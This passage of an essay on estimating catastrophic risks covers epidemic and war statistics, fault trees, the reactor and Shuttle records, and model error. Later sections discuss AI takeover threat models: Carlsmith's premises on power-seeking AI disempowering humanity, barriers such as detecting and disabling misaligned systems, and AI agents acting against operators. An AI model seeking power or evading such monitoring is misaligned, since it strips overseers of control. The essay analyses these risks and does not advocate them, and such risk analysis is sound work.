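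An average of one impact every 700,000 years gives a chance of about 1 in 7,000 per century. But astronomers have found about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre, and none of those is on course to hit the Earth in the next hundred years. If the undiscovered 5% are typical, the chance for this century falls to about 1 in 140,000. The uncertainty about whether any particular asteroid will hit is epistemic, and telescope observations have removed most of it.

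Even for asteroids, physics doesn't cover everything. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that we can estimate how often an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs will come, but have no reliable way to estimate whether people would manage to deflect it.

### Fitting a tail

Nobody can survey future epidemics through a telescope, so an estimate of their tail depends on the list of past ones. A researcher first chooses a measure of size, such as deaths, and a cut-off *u*, and ignores all epidemics smaller than that. For many kinds of events, the sizes above some cut-off roughly follow a power law:

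share of these events that reach size *x* = (*u* / *x*)^*α*.

The exponent *α* determines how quickly large events become rare. If it is 1, epidemics that kill at least ten times as many people are ten times as rare. If it is 0.5, they are only about three times as rare. The usual estimate of *α* is the number of events above the cut-off *u* divided by the sum of ln(*x*/*u*) over those events, where *x* is the size of each event. Multiplying the share of these events that exceed a given size by the number of events above the cut-off per year gives the yearly rate of events that large, which is nearly the same as their yearly probability if they are rare.

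Suppose an epidemic killing at least 100,000 people begins once every ten years on average. The yearly chance of a much worse one depends on the exponent as follows.

| Exponent | At least 1 million deaths | At least 100 million | At least 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2% | 0.32% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 1.8% | 0.056% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |

The estimates from the three exponents differ by a factor of about three for epidemics with a million deaths, which can be partly checked against history, and by a factor of 100 for epidemics with a billion deaths, which have never happened. Telling these exponents apart takes a lot of data. The standard error of an estimated exponent *α* is about *α*/√*n*, where *n* is the number of events. With 25 epidemics and an estimate of 0.75, the 95% interval runs from about 0.45 to 1.05, which is wider than the range in the table.

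### Why averages mislead

*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) lists 72 epidemics between 429 BC and 2020 that each killed at least 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000, but the average was 4.9 million. The Black Death accounts for about 39% of the deaths on the list, and without it the average would be about 3 million.

If event sizes follow a power law with an exponent of 1 or less, the theoretical mean is infinite. The observed average then never settles as data accumulate, because new record events keep pulling it up. Cirillo and Taleb's estimate of the exponent for epidemic deaths is about 0.62. Taken literally, this implies infinite expected deaths, but a disease can't kill more people than are alive. They therefore rescaled the death counts so that the world's population corresponded to infinity, fitted the curve on that scale, and converted the result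 back. For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, this gave a mean of 20.1 million deaths, compared with 13.9 million in the historical data. For all epidemics on the list, it gave 7 million instead of 4.9 million.

Cirillo and Taleb (2020) concluded that it is a mistake to compare the deaths from a new epidemic with those from car accidents or falls from ladders. Ladder falls kill only a few more people in a bad year than in an average one, whereas one epidemic can kill more people than all the others in a century.

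Death tolls from ancient plagues are often little better than anecdotes. Cirillo and Taleb tested whether this affected their result. They randomly changed every toll by up to 20%, 10,000 times, and repeatedly dropped between one and seven epidemics from the list. The exponent stayed below 1 throughout. However, Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, objected that dropping recorded epidemics cannot correct for unrecorded ones. The list contains only one epidemic between 735 and 1485, the Black Death.

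Corral also disputed the shape of the curve. He fitted the same 72 epidemics with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve. This distribution has a long tail, but its mean is finite and its tail eventually falls faster than any power law. He simulated epidemics from it and could not distinguish them from the real data with either of Cirillo and Taleb's main tests. In *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020), he added that a power law describes the 21 largest epidemics well enough, but that the log-normal fits significantly better once smaller ones are included. The power law's exponent also rises with the minimum death toll used in the fit, as expected if the true distribution is log-normal.

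The choice matters a lot far out in the tail. Corral's power law starts at about 33,000 deaths and has an exponent of 0.34. Applying the usual formula to only the 18 epidemics on the list that killed at least a million people gives an exponent of 0.62. The table shows the number of enormous epidemics expected under each curve in a record this long, if nothing capped the death toll.

| Curve | Epidemics fitted | Expected with 1 billion deaths | Expected with 8 billion deaths |
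|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, exponent 0.34 | 43 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Power law, exponent 0.62 | 18 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Log-normal | 72 | 0.18 | 0.03 |

The record contains no epidemic of either size, which is unsurprising under the second and third curves and only mildly surprising under the first. But the yearly chance of an epidemic large enough to kill everyone now alive is about 1 in 4,000 under the first curve and about 1 in 100,000 under the third.

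### Yearly probabilities

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, used a larger dataset of 476 epidemics since 1600. They fitted their curve to the 395 that occurred before the end of 1945, leaving out later ones because vaccines and treatments had changed how epidemics end. They knew the number of deaths for 182 of the 395. They also used a different measure of size, intensity, which is deaths per year as a share of the world's population. The 1918 influenza killed 5.7 people per thousand per year and COVID-19 about 0.33.

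The intensities followed a curve with a power-law tail and an exponent of 0.71. Marani and colleagues assumed that this curve stayed the same over the centuries but let the number of epidemics per year vary, because that number had changed ninefold. Under these assumptions, the yearly chance of an epidemic as intense as that of 1918 ranged from 0.11% to 0.89% over four centuries. At the rate of new outbreaks between 2000 and 2019, it is about 0.11%, or once in 879 years. The yearly chance of an epidemic as intense as COVID-19 is about 0.8%, or once in 129 years.

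These figures replace the ones first published. The original paper gave 400 years for an epidemic like that of 1918 and 59 years for one like COVID-19. In March 2023 the journal published *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, which cut the probabilities by more than half. The original 95% interval for the 1918 figure ran from 332 to 489 years, so the corrected value is far outside it. Such intervals allow for uncertain data but not for model error, the possibility that the calculation itself is wrong.

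More recent estimates are higher. Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues simulated the coming year 100,000 times in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*. They modelled how viruses jump from animals to people, how travellers spread them and how governments respond, rather than extending a curve through past death tolls. They put the yearly chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 at 2–3%. They estimated a 4.2% yearly chance of a respiratory pandemic that kills at least 10 million people, and a 0.6% chance of one that kills at least 100 million. The death tolls include deaths that would go unreported.

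In 2023, Fortune reported that the London company Airfinity put the chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 within ten years at 27.5%. That is about 3.2% a year. This figure and the one from Madhav and colleagues are roughly three or four times the estimate from Marani and colleagues, though part of the gap may arise because intensity and total deaths are different measures. A short, severe pandemic can be more intense than a long one that kills more people.

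Simulations also have weaknesses. The biotechnology company Ginkgo ran the ones behind the 2–3% figure. REPPARE's *When models and reality clash* (2024), a University of Leeds critique of a different Ginkgo report, objects that the company's respiratory model assumed deaths would be distributed across age groups as they were before antibiotics. This overstates young people's risk of dying and therefore the years of life lost. Madhav and colleagues warn that their model becomes unreliable for the very largest pandemics, because nobody knows whether societies would respond with extreme measures or collapse.

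### How long humanity has survived

In April 2021 Marani and colleagues extrapolated their curve to a pandemic that would kill most of the world's population, and estimated that one now occurs at least once every 12,000 years on average. The later correction would presumably lengthen that interval. At one every 12,000 years, more than 16 such pandemics would be expected in the about 200,000 years that humans have existed.

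In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used humanity's 200,000 years of survival to bound the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes. The same reasoning bounds the risk of nuclear war from the years without one. If the yearly risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000, humanity would have had less than a one in a million chance of surviving this long. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been 10%. They concluded that the true risk is almost certainly below the first rate and probably below the second. Counting the two million years for which the genus *Homo* has existed lowers the second bound to 1 in 870,000.

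The bound covers asteroids, volcanoes and natural diseases together, and it is a useful check on extrapolations. The power law with an exponent of 0.34 gives a yearly chance of about 1 in 4,000 that an epidemic would be large enough to kill everyone. If the risk of extinction had been that high throughout the 200,000 years of human history, we would almost certainly not be here. Either the true curve falls below the power law for the largest epidemics, or the risk is far higher now than it used to be. The second possibility is hard to dismiss entirely. For most of human history people had no vaccines, but they lived in small, scattered groups and no disease could cross an ocean in a day.

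### Engineered pathogens

A pathogen that someone designs could be more dangerous than anything in the epidemic record. Natural selection favours pathogens that spread, and lethality matters only if it helps or hinders that spread. A designer could aim for both spread and lethality, or release several pathogens in many cities at once. How often this happens would depend on people's intentions and skills, which have little to do with how often viruses jump from animals to humans. Madhav and colleagues left out both deliberate releases and laboratory accidents for this reason, saying they would need separate models. The survival record doesn't help estimate this risk either, because no one could engineer a virus until a few decades ago.

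Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie tried three methods of estimating the risk of extinction from such pathogens in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017).

Their first method used an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford. The median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100, or about 0.02% a year.

The second estimate started from laboratory accidents. An earlier analysis had estimated a yearly chance of between 0.002% and 0.1% that American research on dangerous viruses would accidentally start a pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to allow for deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four to cover the rest of the world. They assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would cause extinction, which gave a yearly extinction risk of between 1.6 and 80 in 100 million.

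For the third, they used a power law for attacks with chemical and biological weapons, with an exponent of 0.5. If there is one attack a year, the chance that it kills more than 5 billion people is about 1 in 71,000. They assumed that a tenth of attacks on that scale would lead to extinction, which gives a yearly extinction risk of 1.4 in a million.

The highest of these estimates is about 12,500 times the lowest. The last two depend most on the assumptions of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10, neither of which comes from data. Nobody has observed a pandemic that killed billions of people, or what happens to the survivors of one. Changing the 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 would raise the top of the laboratory range to 0.008% a year, within a factor of three of the survey estimate.

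New technology can also change the risk before the change shows up in any record. In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median of 46 biosecurity and biology experts gave a 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median rose to 1.5% if AI systems could match a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems, and fell to 0.4% if synthetic DNA orders were also screened and AI models had stronger safeguards. Most of the experts did not expect AI to reach that level before 2030, but by the time the study appeared, tests had shown that one model already had. These numbers are credences, and the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% reflects the experts' reasoning about how much such an AI would help an attacker, which could not be estimated from past epidemics.

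### Terrorism and war

Terrorist attacks provide far more data than pandemics, but the extra data hardly helps estimate the risk of extinction. titotal took a power law that researchers had fitted to more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years and extended it to the death of the whole human population. This gave a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack would cause extinction in the next 50 years. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's third method also extends a power law from past attacks, but it implies a chance of about 7 in 100,000 over the same period, roughly 23,000 times higher.

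titotal advises against taking the 3 in a billion seriously. The data cover three powers of ten in the number of deaths, while the extrapolation covers another seven. A slight downward bend in the line, too small to notice in the data, could make the answer a thousand times smaller. The slope also varied a good deal over the 50 years, so there is little reason to expect it to hold for the next 50.

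To extrapolate from past wars, researchers first have to decide what to measure. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted a power law to the number of battle deaths per war in *Only the Dead* (2019). On his curve, a new war has a 1 in 200 chance of being at least twice as bad as the Second World War, and a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing 8 billion people. But a war that killed 8 billion people over several generations would not necessarily end humanity, because children would still be born. Researchers can instead fit the share of the world's population that dies in battle each year. In the worst year between 1816 and 2014 that share was 0.15%, so extinction would require a share nearly 700 times larger than any in the data.

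A power law fitted to the worst tenth of those years gives a yearly extinction risk of about 0.012%, or nearly 1% over 77 years, close to the result from Braumoeller's curve. A generalised Pareto distribution, a more flexible curve that includes the power law as a special case, gives a risk of exactly zero, because the best-fitting version has an upper limit below 100%. Both curves match the observed years almost perfectly. The median risk across the hundred best-fitting curves is less than one in a trillion if half of those who die in wars are combatants. If combatants are a much smaller share, the data on combatants imply much higher total death tolls, and the median risk can be more than 10,000 times as high.

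*Can a pandemic cause human extinction?* fits power laws to increasingly extreme parts of the tail of yearly epidemic deaths, measured as a share of the world's population. The same approach had made extinction through conflict look astronomically unlikely, but it did not do so for pandemics, because their tail falls more slowly. The ranking of pandemics above conflict is probably more trustworthy than any of the numbers. However, it only covers wars and diseases like those in the record, and most worries about a war ending humanity involve weapons that hardly appear in that record.

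### Counting AI harms

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, has more than a thousand entries. They include fatal crashes of self-driving cars, wrongful arrests after mistaken face recognition, and frauds that used cloned voices. One could try to extrapolate from these to larger harms, as NASA does from small asteroid impacts to larger ones.

Suppose a list contained 200 incidents that each killed at least one person, and five of them killed at least ten. The exponent would be about 1.6, and the chance that the next fatal incident would kill 8 billion people would be about 1 in 7,000 trillion. If 20 of the 200 had killed at least ten, the exponent would be 1 and the chance would be 1 in 8 billion. Fifteen more incidents with at least ten deaths would therefore raise the estimated chance about 900,000 times. titotal expects that a real count would give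 a very low probability of extinction, but adds that there are too few AI deaths to establish a trend and that the estimate would apply to current AI rather than the future systems that people worry about.

More incidents would fix only the first of those problems. Small asteroids are a guide to large ones because the same collisions and orbits produce both. Accidents in which a self-driving car fails to see a pedestrian are a poor guide to the risk of an AI system taking control from its operators, because they happen when a system isn't capable enough, and taking control would require a very capable one. Trends can fail badly when a new mechanism appears. The largest bombs in use in 1944 weighed about five tonnes. The next year the United States dropped an atomic bomb equal to 15,000 tonnes of TNT, which would have looked absurdly unlikely on any curve fitted to the explosive power of earlier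 bombs.

The number of AI incidents also depends on how many people use AI and how many journalists report on it. If incidents double in a year while use triples, the average use has become safer even though the count has risen. Developers replace their systems so quickly that by the time there are enough incidents to fit a curve, most of them involve systems that few people still use.

Counts are much more useful for harms that repeat. Regulators can compare deaths per mile in self-driving cars with those for human drivers, and banks can record how much money is lost to each AI-assisted fraud. With enough frauds of different sizes, researchers could fit a curve to the tail of the losses and estimate the chance of a much larger one, at least while the technology and the defences stayed roughly the same. Incidents in which AI agents act against their operators' instructions would be more relevant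 to a loss of control. If these caused damage on many scales, from deleted files to disabled power grids, researchers could use them as they use small epidemics, but would likewise have to decide whether a curve fitted to them also holds for the largest events.

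## Risk models built step by step, from reactors to AI

Engineers often need the probability of an accident that has never happened and has no smaller versions to extrapolate from. They break the accident into steps that have happened often enough to estimate their probabilities, such as a power cut or a stuck valve, and then combine those probabilities. Researchers have used the same method for false nuclear alarms and for AI catastrophe, although most of the steps leading to an AI catastrophe have never happened either.

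### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with something going wrong and works forwards, branching each time a safeguard either works or fails. A fault tree starts with the accident and works backwards to its causes. It joins them with AND gates, where every cause has to occur, and OR gates, where one is enough. The rules are

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

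Suppose a plant loses mains power once every ten years and then needs at least one of two backup generators to keep a reactor cool. A generator fails to start if its battery is flat, which happens 0.6% of the time, or if its fuel is contaminated, which happens 0.4% of the time. The OR gate gives almost exactly 1%. The plant loses all power only if both generators fail, so the AND gate gives 1% × 1%, or 1 in 10,000. If the staff then fail to restore power in time in one case out of ten, the yearly chance of an accident is

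0.1 × 0.0001 × 0.1 = 1 in a million.

Measuring a rate of 1 in a million directly would take millions of years of operation, but a few thousand test starts are enough to estimate how often a generator fails to start.

Multiplying 1% by 1% assumes that the second generator is no more likely to fail when the first one has. Suppose both draw their fuel from the same tank. The figures for the individual parts are still correct, but contaminated fuel can stop both generators at once, so the chance that both fail is about 0.4% instead of 0.01%. The yearly risk of an accident rises from 1 in a million to about 1 in 25,000. Engineers call the shared tank a common cause, and testing each generator separately would never reveal it.

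### The reactor and Shuttle records

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure in a complex system. The study examined two American reactors and estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. A review panel concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, but could not say whether the estimate was too high or too low. In March 1979 about half the core of a reactor melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

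The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so at the study's rate, about one core melt would be expected. There have been at least five: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. If core melts were independent, the probability of five or more would be only 0.4%. But the three at Fukushima had a common cause, because an earthquake cut the mains power and the tsunami flooded most of the backup generators. If Fukushima is counted as one accident, the total falls to three, and the probability of three or more is 8%.

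Chernobyl's reactor was also a Soviet design unlike any in the study. American reactors have had one core melt in roughly 5,000 reactor-years, and at the predicted rate the chance of at least one was about 22%. The predicted rate was probably too low, but by a factor of a few rather than a thousand. The study was more accurate about the causes of accidents than about their overall rate. It identified small leaks and operator errors as major sources of risk, and both played a part at Three Mile Island, where a valve stuck open and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling.

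NASA's managers did much worse. After the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission of inquiry, found that managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Shuttles flew 135 times in total, and two, Challenger and Columbia, were lost with everyone on board. The chance of at least two losses in 135 flights is 39% at the engineers' rate and about one in a million at the managers'.

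Challenger broke up because hot gas escaped through a joint in a booster rocket. The joint had two rubber seals, the second as a backup, but cold weather had stiffened both. Anyone who multiplied the failure rates of the two seals would have wrongly treated the failures as independent, as did the analyst who didn't know about the fuel tank.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the engineers' warnings about Challenger with warnings about AI. It concedes that the AI warnings have less objective evidence behind them, but calls this a difference of degree, because the engineers had no large statistical trials either. The difference is still large, since forecasters of AI catastrophe have nothing comparable to the record of earlier rocket launches. Feynman reported that a safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, about 1 in 24, and he thought that with special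 care the rate might fall below 1 in 100. Engineers had also found damaged seals on boosters from earlier Shuttle flights.

### When the argument may be wrong

The managers' figure was the probability of losing a Shuttle if their reasoning was right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that this is true of every risk assessment. If X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument behind the estimate is sound, then

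P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

A report supplies only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe X if the report's argument A is sound. Suppose this probability is one in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if there is a flaw. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, so the total probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the argument would almost certainly have been flawed.

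The same formula would have helped with the Shuttle. Someone who gave the managers a 90% chance of being right, and otherwise trusted the engineers, would have reached a risk of about 1 in 1,000 per flight. That is still too low, but a hundred times higher than the managers' figure.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of cases, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. The theory or the model can also be wrong. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the reactions of one form of lithium.

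Particle colliders are the main test case. Some people feared that a collider in New York State could create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself, and a safety analysis put the chance below two in a billion per year. The analysis needed about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the bound. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a real gap in the analysis, which relied on the survival of planets and stars without allowing for the anthropic shadow.

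Their corrected bound was below 1 in a trillion, lower than the original, so the risk was tiny even though the original argument was flawed. The weakest part of the formula is P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe given a flaw, because nobody has a good way to estimate it, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge. If that chance is 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total in their example falls to 2 in a billion. If it is 1 in 100, the total rises to 1 in 100,000. The formula therefore shows that the report's figure is unreliable but doesn't supply a reliable replacement.

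A safety case is more reliable when it rests on more than one independent argument. For the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, physicists argued that any black holes it produced would evaporate. They added that any that didn't would probably keep an electric charge, in which case those created by cosmic rays would already have done visible damage. Finally, they argued that even stable, uncharged black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If three independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are wrong is one in a million, unless they share a mistake. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), however, suggests a chance of 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 that the collider's safety assessment was in error, which would account for nearly all of the remaining risk.

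Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. With no plausible mechanism either way, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel. They also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take reported risks at face value, a reported risk of one in a billion still becomes about one in 10 million.

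Allowing for model error raises these totals only because the original estimates are so small that almost any alternative is higher. The same allowance could raise or lower an estimate of 5% or 50%.

### Carlsmith's six premises

After their work on nuclear war, Barrett and Baum (2016) applied this kind of modelling to AI in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*. Carlsmith (2021) later produced the best-known step-by-step estimate in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. He considered one route to disaster, in which people lose control of AI systems that seek power. He divided it into six premises and gave each a credence, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

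| Premise, by 2070 | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how gaining power would help them | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
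| Some of these systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The premises form an AND gate, and Carlsmith gives reasons for each probability but no frequencies. He put the third premise at only 40% partly because he expected testing to expose many dangerous systems before anyone deployed them. For the fifth, he noted that $1 trillion in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the disempowerment of humanity.

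He called the numbers unstable. His low-end and high-end inputs gave totals of about 1% and 40%, and his own central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note gives no new figures for the premises, so readers can't tell which judgements had changed. Raising only the first two premises, even to 100%, would give 9.9%.

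Critics object that splitting a risk into many steps lowers the estimate whatever the subject. Many people hesitate to give any uncertain claim more than about 80%. Five steps at 80% each multiply to 33%, ten to 11% and twenty to 1%, so an analyst can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, calls this the "multiple stage fallacy".

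People may also fail to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. If the first four hold, AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage despite every precaution, so a forecaster who judges the fifth premise while picturing today's world will probably give it too low a probability. A catastrophe could also happen without all six premises being true. For example, a careless laboratory might deploy a dangerous system that didn't look attractive. Carlsmith accepted this last point and said he would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

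He also tried rewording the argument. A version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, gives 4.6%, and versions that estimate the chance of avoiding catastrophe give about 95%. He admitted that he already knew the longer version's answer, so this is weak evidence that the number of steps didn't matter. He also pointed out that a shorter argument can hide necessary steps, so someone who simply says "10%" has skipped six questions that still bear on the answer.

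Model error could raise or lower the 5% estimate. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the whole argument is misconceived. If the risk in that case is 1%, the overall probability falls from 5% to 3%, and if it is 20%, the probability rises to 12.5%.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the opposite end and ask how humanity might survive over the next few thousand years. They describe four barriers:

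- Scientific obstacles prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy humanity.
- People can reliably detect and disable any system that does have such goals.

Humanity survives if at least one barrier holds. The probability of destruction is therefore the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. "Destruction" here covers extinction, near-extinction and a loss of meaningful human choice.

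| Forecaster | Chance that each barrier holds, if the earlier ones fail | Destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% each | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% each | 6.25% |
| Believer in well-behaved AI | 10%, 20%, 50%, 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% each | 65.6% |

The optimist's and pessimist's probabilities differ by a factor of nine for each barrier and by a factor of 6,561 for destruction. Someone who gives each barrier a 5% to 25% chance of holding gets a 32% to 81% chance of destruction. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. If the first two barriers together have at most an 80% chance of stopping powerful AI, keeping the risk below 5% requires at least 75% confidence that one of the other two will hold. They argue that each barrier faces serious difficulties, and that sceptics who dismiss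 stories of destruction as speculative rely on survival stories that are speculative too.

This model is about survival, but its arithmetic resembles Carlsmith's. In both, a catastrophe requires every item on a list to go wrong, so adding items lowers the estimated probability. Someone who has no idea how likely any item is and gives each 50% gets 1.6% from Carlsmith's six premises and 6.25% from this model's four barriers.

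One could equally list the things that all have to go right to avoid catastrophe. Survival might require that researchers find a way to make AI safe, that every leading developer use it, that nobody steal an unsafe system, and that the method keep working as AI improves. A 50% chance for each gives a 6.25% chance of survival and a 93.75% chance of catastrophe. Guessing 50% for every step therefore makes catastrophe unlikely if one success is enough to prevent it, and very likely if one failure is enough to cause it. A forecaster who has no evidence about the individual steps will get an answer that mostly reflects how the steps are arranged, which is the same problem that the principle of indifference has.

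The right layout depends on how the safeguards work, and a realistic model would probably need both layouts. Cappelen and colleagues treat the detection of dangerous systems as a single barrier, but they argue against relying on it because it would have to succeed repeatedly as developers build more powerful systems. If detection had to succeed 20 times, with a 95% chance each time, it would have only a 36% chance of succeeding in all 20.

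### Grossi's reply

Marco Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds? Risk and uncertainty about AI existential risk*, objects that the barriers are less independent than they look. The best way to monitor powerful AI may be to use other AI systems, which works only if those systems have acceptable goals. If the third barrier fails, so does this kind of monitoring. If half of monitoring's 50% chance of success comes from such methods, only 25% remains once the third barrier has failed, and the probability of destruction rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. If instead monitoring could work in three equally likely ways, one relying on well-behaved AI, one on a ban and one on neither, only the last is still available when the first three barriers have failed, and the probability of destruction rises to 10.4%.

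This is the same problem as the shared fuel tank. The formula already accounts for it, because the term for monitoring is the probability that monitoring works *given* that the other barriers have failed. An estimate of 50% needs no correction if the person has considered that condition, but people who say 50% because they have no idea probably haven't.

Grossi also describes two kinds of uncertainty that no choice of numbers for the four barriers would capture. The first, state-space uncertainty, is about whether the list of possibilities is complete. One could add a fifth barrier for "other survival stories" and give it a 50% chance, which would halve the risk to 3.1%. But if that barrier were really four separate stories with a 50% chance each, the risk would fall to 0.4%. Since nobody knows how many unknown stories there are, he concludes that the fifth barrier has no sensible probability,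 or even a sensible range, and that the total risk probably has neither.

That conclusion seems too strong for practical purposes, since people routinely make decisions with lists that may be incomplete. But unknown ways to survive lower the total risk in this model, while unknown routes to catastrophe would raise it in Carlsmith's, and nobody can tell which effect is larger.

Option uncertainty is uncertainty about the consequences of an action. In the model, an attempt to ban AI research either succeeds or fails, and a failed attempt leaves the other barriers as they were. Grossi imagines a ban that cuts off research funding while AI keeps improving, partly through its own efforts. People would understand the resulting systems less well and find them harder to monitor. The systems might also treat humanity as a threat because it tried to prevent them from existing. So the probability of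 one step depends on what people do about another, which a fixed list of percentages can't represent.

### Averages over wide ranges

People disagree so much about the individual steps that the method of combining their answers can change the result more than tenfold. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, asked 42 people interested in AI risk for their probabilities on a version of Carlsmith's premises, assuming that someone builds advanced AI. Multiplying the average answer for each step gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe from AI outside human control. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which multiplied one randomly chosen answer per step. The geometric mean of the results was 1.6%. About half the simulations gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more.

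The results are lopsided because a low answer changes a product more than a high one does. Four steps at 60% each multiply to 13%. A fifth step at 10% cuts this to 1.3%, and no sixth step can raise it again, because even a step at 100% leaves it unchanged. Bates concludes that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, but that if we don't, it may be much higher than most people think.

The first part of this is right if the chain and the spread of answers are right, but 1.6% is not the probability of catastrophe. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 35%. The geometric mean is 1.9%, but the chance of catastrophe is the ordinary average, 17.6%, so an insurer who charged for a 1.9% risk would lose money in the long run. For the same reason, the ordinary average of the simulations should be close to the original 18.7%. Bates acknowledges that the geometric mean may not give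 fair betting odds and puts more weight on the spread of results than on any single figure.

The spread comes from disagreement among 42 people, and one respondent's low answer is not evidence that a corresponding low-risk world exists. Taking the estimate for each step from a different person also separates views that belong together, since someone who thinks AI will be hard to align may also think it will be hard to stop. Bates adds that respondents understood "alignment" in different ways and could not enter a range.

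The survey offers a rough test of the objection to long chains. Respondents estimated the probability of each step and also gave an overall probability directly. The direct estimates averaged 23.2%, compared with 18.7% from multiplying the steps. Among the 14 respondents who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Dividing the question into steps lowered the answer, as the critics would expect, but not by much. However, people who answer both questions in one sitting may adjust one answer to fit the other.

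### Newer models of AI risk

A model can be useful even to people who don't trust its final estimate. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* gives an example from California, where environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and government agencies had argued for decades about what to do with old offshore oil platforms. After a model focused the argument on specific assumptions, 20 of the 22 organisations agreed on a plan. Those organisations could check many of their assumptions, which is harder with AI, but two people can at least use a model to find which step they disagree about.

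Regulators have begun to ask for such models. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts, report no consensus on what those methods are. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) that most published estimates cover only part of the problem. Developers test, for example, whether an AI system can write a convincing fraudulent email. The test result is an input to a risk model, which also requires information about who would use the system, against whom, and what defences they would meet.

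Touzet and colleagues sketch how the old diagrams could supply the rest. One of their event trees begins when a developer releases a model that is very good at phishing, the use of fake messages to steal passwords, without adequate safeguards. The later branches depend on whether criminals adapt the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect the new method, and whether the attackers reach critical infrastructure. The outcomes range from minor disruption to a widespread power failure. Analysts can test some of these steps and ask experts about others. They can then enter a range of probabilities for each step instead of a single number, run thousands of simulations, and revise the ranges as evidence arrives.

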